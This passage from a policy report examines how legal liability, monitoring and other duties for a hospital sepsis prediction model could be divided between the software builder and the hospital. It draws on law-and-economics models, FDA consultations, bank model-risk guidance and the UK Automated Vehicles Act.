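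Some American states impose joint liability only on a defendant whose share of the fault exceeds a threshold, so it can matter whether a court adds the staff's share to the hospital's. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 45% of the fault on an employer and 19% on its employee. The court added the two shares, which put the employer over the state's 60% threshold and made it jointly liable. Blaming a nurse for missing the sepsis could therefore increase what the hospital has to pay.

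A firm that has paid more than its share can often seek a contribution from the other, subject to their contract. The table shows how the firms could finally divide the $2 million under three contracts, if joint liability applies and both can pay.

| Contract term | If the family collects from the hospital | If the family collects from the builder |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant term | Hospital $1.2 million, builder $0.8 million | Hospital $1.2 million, builder $0.8 million |
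| Both firms' liability capped at $300,000 | Hospital $1.7 million, builder $0.3 million | Hospital $0.3 million, builder $1.7 million |
| Hospital indemnifies the builder without a cap | Hospital $2 million | Hospital $2 million |

The second row holds only if the cap covers claims for contribution, which depends on the cap's wording. If it does, the family's choice of defendant matters more than the court's division of fault. In the third row, the court's division makes no difference.

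In Europe too, a builder could lose in court under strict liability rules and then recover the whole bill from the hospital under an indemnity. The Product Liability Directive stops a builder from limiting what it owes the family, but not from seeking reimbursement from the hospital. Some countries restrict unfair standard terms even between businesses, so courts there might not enforce such an indemnity. In one special case, the Directive itself lets a small software firm agree with the company that builds its software into a larger product that the company will not seek repayment from the firm.

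A hospital that pays first may find it harder to recover the money. In England and Wales it can seek a contribution from the software firm under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but it has to show that the firm was itself liable for the patient's harm. Lawton and colleagues point out that the patient sued the doctor because this was difficult to show. The hospital's contract with the firm may also rule out a contribution. Article 5 of the EU Directive offers another route by letting a party that has legally taken over the injured person's rights bring the claim. If national law gives those rights to the hospital's insurer once it has paid the family, the insurer could demand the software firm's evidence and use the presumptions of defect and causation.

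The two firms would then argue about what caused the missed alert, perhaps years after the death. The hospital would need to show which model version was running, what threshold it had set, what scores the patient received and when it told the builder about the geriatric unit. Mello advises hospitals to record the exact version of each tool they use. If the hospital had deleted the scores after 30 days, it might not be able to prove that the model had failed, even if the builder was mostly to blame.

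## Which firm should carry which duty

Rules about who pays after a death also affect how careful each firm is beforehand. If a builder knows that an indemnity will pass every claim to the hospital, it gains little from testing its model on more varied patients. Writers on law and economics have proposed several principles for dividing responsibility, but these principles often assign it to different firms.

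### Six principles and three failures

Suppose a hospital with mostly elderly patients buys a sepsis model that the builder trained on younger people. A second hospital replaces its lactate analyser after using the model for a year. A third changes nothing, but the builder issues an update that misses cases the old version caught. The table shows who would be responsible in each case under each principle.

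| Principle | Older patients at a new site | New analyser after a year | Builder's faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Both | Deployer | Builder |
| Knowledge | Each has half | Each has half | Builder |
| Foreseeability | Both | Both | Builder |
| Benefit | Both | Both | Both |
| Ability to pay | The richer firm | The richer firm | The richer firm |
| Least-cost avoider | Builder for training data, deployer for a local test | Deployer, once warned | Builder |

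*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites Fraser and Suzor's argument that accountability makes sense only when one party has both control and knowledge at the same time. With the new analyser, neither firm has both, because the hospital chooses the machine and the builder knows more about how it will affect the model. Applied strictly, this test would excuse both firms. It is more useful as a reason to make the builder pass on what it knows, because the builder can share knowledge in a document much more easily than it can gain control over a hospital's laboratory by contract.

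Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the final user of an AI system may not know about a risk: suppliers keep it confidential, suppliers don't know about it either, or it arises only when several firms' components work together. A duty to disclose solves only the first. Reed and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, with the regulated user still primarily responsible. They study AI agents that act without human approval, which are less predictable than a sepsis alert, but knowledge is split between firms in much the same way. Microsoft funded the research, and making users primarily responsible would suit a large builder, though Reed and colleagues also want regulation to reach suppliers.

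Foreseeability limits blame to risks a party could have predicted. Any builder could foresee that some adult inpatients would be elderly. No builder could have described COVID-19 in 2018, but both firms could have foreseen that something would change eventually. A firm can therefore have an excuse for failing to prevent a particular shift but not for failing to watch for shifts.

Under the benefit principle, whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its costs. This supports compensating patients, who did not choose the software, but gives little basis for choosing between two firms that both gain from the sale. Assigning liability by ability to pay protects the patient's award, but the same firm is liable whichever one made the mistake, so a careless start-up that sells to a wealthy hospital system would face little risk of liability.

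Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Steven Shavell, an economist and legal scholar, later worked out how different liability rules affect the care people take. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D summarise Shavell's approach in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026): liability belongs with the party that can reduce harm at least cost, and a party not exposed to liability will invest too little in prevention. This approach gives a clear answer for the faulty update and a fairly clear one for the analyser. It is less helpful for the elderly patients, because the cheapest way to protect them may be both for the builder to collect better data and for the hospital to run a test.

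### A model with two firms

A simple numerical example shows what goes wrong when the law makes only one firm responsible. The builder takes care by using varied training data, giving clear instructions and testing updates. The deployer takes care by validating the model locally and monitoring it. The figures are invented, and "expected harm" is the expected value, in money, of patients' injuries.

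| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Builder only | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Deployer only | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Both | 18 | 25 | 43 |

If the builder alone is liable, the hospital pays nothing for injuries and saves 8 by not testing. The builder takes care because doing so reduces its bill from 100 to 80, which is also the total cost. If the hospital alone is liable, the builder has no reason to spend 10 on care. The hospital takes care by itself, which reduces both its bill and the total cost from 100 to 68. Real hospitals have other reasons to protect their patients, so they are less careless than this example implies, but liability still gives the exempt firm no extra reason to act.

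Now suppose the builder is liable unless the hospital was negligent, in which case the hospital pays for everything. A careless hospital would pay at least 70, while a careful one spends 8 and pays no damages, so the hospital takes care. Knowing this, the builder expects to pay 60 if it is careless and 10 + 25 = 35 if it is careful, so it takes care too. The total falls to 43.

The reverse rule, under which the hospital is liable unless the builder was negligent, also gives 43. Both rules make each firm careful and differ only in who pays for the remaining 25 of harm, so the model can't show who should pay. One consideration, suggested by Shavell's work, is that a firm that pays for harm even when it has been careful also has a reason to do less of the risky activity. A builder might then hesitate to sell to hospitals unlike any it has tested, or a hospital might use the alert on fewer wards.

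In principle, the firms could also reach 43 by contract under any of these rules. A hospital that bears all the liability would save 35 if the builder took care, so it should be willing to pay the builder the 10 that care costs. But the hospital usually can't check whether the builder did the work, and there is little evidence of such a bargain in the contracts available to Epic's customers.

### Many sites, hidden care and empty pockets

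The builder's care often needs doing only once, however many hospitals it serves. If it serves 20, its cost of 10 comes to 0.5 per hospital, while each hospital still spends its own 8. Some improvements are worth making only at this scale. Suppose the builder's care cost 200 in total and saved each hospital 35, or 700 altogether. If the hospitals were liable, each would pay at most 35 for it and would prefer to let the other 19 pay. A builder liable at all 20 sites would spend the 200 because it would save the full 700. This is the strongest economic reason to leave the remaining harm with the builder.

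The negligence rule also works only if courts can tell whether the hospital was careful. If they can't tell and always excuse the hospital, the result is the same as making the builder solely liable, and the total rises to 80. If they always blame the hospital, the total is 68. A fixed division of damages does better with these numbers. As long as the builder's share is between about 29% and 82%, taking care saves each firm more than it costs, and the total stays at 43. But a fixed share weakens each firm's incentive to take care, which matters when care is expensive. If the builder's care cost 20, it would still be worthwhile because it would prevent 35 of harm. But a builder paying half the damages would save only 17.5, so it wouldn't take care, and the total would be 68 instead of 53.

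Good records make care easier to observe. A court can read the date of a silent run or a notice about a new analyser, but it will struggle to judge whether an analyst thought hard about the results. Hospitals may therefore concentrate on work that leaves a record.

Shavell also studied defendants who cannot pay in full. Suppose claims are rare but large, and the builder's assets cover only a fifth of them. Under the rule that gave a total of 43, the builder would now pay 12 (a fifth of 60) if it took no care and 10 + 5 = 15 if it did, so it takes none. The hospital still takes care, so the total is 68, and 48 of the 60 in harm goes uncompensated. If the law made the hospital pay that shortfall, the hospital would save 28 by getting the builder to take care, so it would have a reason to choose a solvent supplier or insist on insurance.

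A wealthy builder behaves the same way if families can recover for only a fifth of the harm. This may be usual for sepsis, because causation is so hard to prove. Fear of lawsuits alone will then produce too little care, so regulators have a case for requiring specific precautions.

### The dispute over who should monitor

The two industries have argued more openly about monitoring than about any other precaution. The FDA received more than 100 comments after it asked in 2025 for views on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, according to MedTech Dive.

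Hospitals want builders to monitor the models. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argues that vendors must answer for "the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell", because hospitals cannot see inside the models and many rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor them. It proposes vendor standards covering performance measures, thresholds for further investigation and notices to users. The American College of Surgeons argued similarly on behalf of clinicians. The model above supports their best argument, since one monitoring system could serve every customer. But a builder that watches inputs and scores remotely doesn't learn which patients developed sepsis. Unless hospitals record outcomes, the builder won't know whether the changes it detects do harm.

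The association also asked the FDA to exempt clinical decision-support tools from any monitoring standards. It argued that Congress excluded some of them from device law and that hospitals may need a tool for only about six months. The exemption would undercut the association's main request by leaving hospitals to monitor many of the models they most often buy. The letter's proposal to add a category to the FDA's reporting system is smaller and easier to support. The system has categories for malfunction, injury and death, and the new one would cover mismatches between a model's training data and the population it serves.

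Device makers oppose new universal duties. In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* (2026), the trade group AdvaMed argues that the FDA should rely on its existing quality management rules. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association points out that these rules already require companies to collect feedback, handle complaints, control faulty products and make improvements. The argument is reasonable, because a second set of rules could duplicate the first, and a tool that measures an old fracture doesn't need the same surveillance as one that warns of sepsis. But a complaint system depends on somebody noticing a problem, and it is hard to notice when a tool fails to give an alert.

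The manufacturers' association also suggested that "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may carry lower risk and need no monitoring after sale. For distribution shift, the opposite is closer to the truth, because although a locked model cannot learn something wrong after sale, it also cannot adapt when its patients change. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model was locked, and its alerts still surged when the pandemic began.

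Patients asked for more openness about how AI affects their care. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient advocacy group, wrote in comments quoted by MedTech Dive that people experience an AI failure as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about their care, which standard reports rarely capture. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted builders and hospitals to tell patients when AI affects their care and when a model changes. Their best argument is that patients bear the harm while neither firm gains much from publishing bad results. One reply is that raw figures can mislead. A model's measured sensitivity at a small hospital may fall by 10 points through chance, and a hospital that tests carefully could look worse than one that never tests. Publishing margins of error and pooling small hospitals' results would solve most of these problems.

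The FDA has since moved slowly and has not imposed a general monitoring duty on either side. In January 2026 it exempted more decision-support tools from device rules (MedTech Dive, 2026). Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising its 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices after sale. An earlier FDA list had given that guidance lower priority. Even the final version would not be legally binding.

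In August, the FDA (2026) opened a separate consultation on generative AI devices, which also covered monitoring after sale. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the old disagreement reappeared. ATA Action, a telehealth group, called for manufacturer accountability, according to Pennic's *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. A sepsis alert would score low on independence and high on seriousness, so a regulator that combined the two could still conclude that it needs close monitoring.

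Under a sensible division, the builder would monitor inputs and scores across all its customers, and hospitals would record and report outcomes. Each would do what it can do most cheaply, but the builder would need the hospitals' data, and the hospitals would need the builder's analysis.

### Banks and the models they buy

American bank supervisors put most of the work on the deployer. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, set detailed expectations for models that banks bought from vendors. According to IBM, these included checking the vendor, assessing the model's data and assumptions, finding other ways to validate the model when its code was secret, and testing its results on the bank's own customers.

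The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but still treats it as sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and development data, validate it, and keep checking that it is accurate and fit for purpose. A bank that customises a vendor's model should document, justify and evaluate its changes. Hospitals that train a model locally could adopt that practice with almost no change.

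SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the expectations for vendor models as "streamlined". The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) found mixed reactions among specialists, some of whom worried about banks that depend heavily on vendors. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, which regulates national banks, promises a further request for information on banks' use of AI.

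Large banks can carry this duty because they employ specialists and lose their own money when they misjudge defaults, but when a sepsis model fails, the patient suffers most of the loss. A remote hospital with 3,000 encounters a year is also much more like a community bank than a $30 billion bank, and the supervisors generally leave community banks out of their guidance. The guidance also places no duties on vendors, so a bank gets the information it needs only if it can bargain for it.

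### Automated driving and declared limits

Britain took a different approach to self-driving vehicles. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government judges whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally in certain locations and circumstances, which engineers call its operating domain. The authorisation must specify that domain. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer, which is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test. The entity must also be of good financial standing.

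If a vehicle no longer meets the test in every place it is allowed to drive, the government can suspend or narrow its authorisation. It can also suspend the authorisation on suspicion while it investigates. Under the Act, the person in the driving seat is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives itself, though this protection did not take effect when the Act passed (UK Parliament, 2024). Much of the scheme still depends on detailed regulations, and Carrilho gives 2027 as the government's target for full operation, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

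A sepsis model could have a specific operating domain, such as adults on medical wards with a blood count within the hour and lactate measured on one of three named analysers. This would be much better than a broad description such as "adult patients at risk of deterioration". The builder would answer for the model's performance within the domain, and a hospital that used the model outside the domain would do so at its own risk.

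The comparison with cars is imperfect in some important ways. A car can often detect that it is leaving its domain and prompt a person to take over, but a sepsis model that can check a patient's age may be unable to detect that a new infection has changed what a fever means. A crash is also easier to notice than a missed alert. A builder that answers for everything inside the domain has a reason to define it narrowly, and might exclude patients over 80, who may need the warning most. The government decides what to authorise for vehicles, whereas the builder of a sepsis model outside device law would set the boundary alone.

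Even under this scheme, the deployer has duties. Where nobody in the vehicle is in charge, the Act lets the government license an operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. It also allows rules requiring the self-driving entity and the operator to share information with public authorities, manufacturers and insurers. British driving law and American bank guidance start from opposite positions on who is responsible, but both expect the organisation running the system to notice when it goes wrong.

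### Joint liability, shared monitoring and insurance

Under common-enterprise liability, the law would treat the builder and hospital as one business when a patient brings a claim. As with joint liability, a family could collect the full award from either firm, but it would not have to make the hardest technical argument, which is whether the training data or the local monitoring was to blame. The rule would not improve care if the firms' contract then passed the whole bill to the hospital, because the builder's share would be zero and the total in the model would return to 68. The rule would therefore need a minimum share that neither firm could sign away.

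Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrower version, in which negligent deployers and users of generative AI would be jointly liable. They point to Nevada and Oregon, which normally make each negligent defendant pay only its own share but keep joint liability for some environmental harm. They accept that their rule could slow the adoption of AI but think the extra investment in safety would justify the delay. In hospitals, whether it would depends on the product, because delaying a good alert could lead to deaths, while delaying a poor one would not harm patients. Their version is fairer than full common-enterprise liability because a blameless hospital would owe nothing, but the family would again have to prove negligence.

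Small hospitals see too few cases to detect a decline in a model's performance quickly, a problem that shared monitoring can address and liability can't. If an update cuts a sepsis model's sensitivity from 60% to 50%, an 80% chance of detecting the change requires about 385 sepsis cases before the update and 385 after it. A hospital with 66 cases a year would take almost six years to collect the second group, while fifty such hospitals together would take about six weeks.

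The United States is about to try something like this. ECRI (2026), a patient-safety non-profit, announced on 3 December that the FDA had contracted it to monitor AI-enabled devices in real use. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish dashboards. An independent monitor has less reason than a builder to overlook bad results. But the hospitals that volunteer will probably be those with staff to spare, and a contract for monitoring devices may not cover the sepsis models inside record systems.

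A national body also can't act at the bedside. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urges hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. The article adds that overriding one result, suspending a device across a unit and deciding it is safe to restart are separate decisions, and that each needs a named person.

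Insurance could pay families sooner and protect them from being left with nothing by a builder that can't afford compensation. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* explains that British law already requires insurers to compensate victims of automated-vehicle accidents. The insurers can then claim against whoever was responsible. Copying this for sepsis would be difficult. An insurer can establish that a car hit someone, but after a death from sepsis it would either have to argue about causation or pay for deaths that no alert could have prevented.

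Insurance also affects incentives. In the model, when the hospital is careful, a careful builder causes 35 less expected harm than a careless one. If an insurer can verify the builder's care and cut the premium by 35, the builder will spend 10 on care to earn the discount. But if every builder pays the same premium, the careless ones save 10. Insurers would therefore need test results from many sites, and they have few past claims to use in setting premiums.

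### Who should do what

The division below gives each task to the firm with the means to do it. When neither firm was negligent, the builder pays compensation, since it can spread the cost across customers and decides how widely to sell. Making the builder pay is the most debatable choice, because a hospital could also insure against the loss and decides how heavily to rely on the alert.

| Duty | Who should carry it | Main reason | Strongest objection |
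|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the training patients, the outcome definition and the results at each test site | Builder | It has the facts, and one document serves every customer | Rivals may copy it and buyers may not read it |
| Train and test on varied hospitals | Builder | One round of work protects every site | No builder can test every combination of differences |
| Check data feeds and run the model silently | Deployer, with the builder's software and advice | The hospital holds the patients' records | Small hospitals lack staff and cases |
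| Set the threshold and plan the response | Deployer | It knows how many alerts its staff can handle | It may have too few cases to choose well |
| Monitor inputs and scores | Builder, using summaries from each hospital | It can automate the work and compare sites | It has an interest in finding nothing wrong |
| Measure missed cases | Deployer, through a shared body if it is small | Hospitals learn which patients had sepsis | Treatment and local definitions distort the count |
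| Report changes in patients, equipment or treatment | Deployer | It hears of them first | It can't tell which ones matter unless the builder lists them |
| Test updates, give notice and keep the old version running for a time | Builder | It makes the change and chooses the date | Waiting can leave a known fault in use |
| Switch off an unsafe alert | Deployer, with prompt warnings from the builder about faults elsewhere | It can act within minutes and arrange other checks | A false alarm could cost patients a useful warning |
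| Repair the model | Builder | The hospital can't redesign it | A repair for one hospital may harm patients at another |
| Compensate the patient | Whichever firm was negligent, both jointly if both were, and the builder if neither was | Both firms have a reason to take care, and the patient doesn't bear the remaining loss | The builder would pay for events it could not foresee, and would raise its prices |
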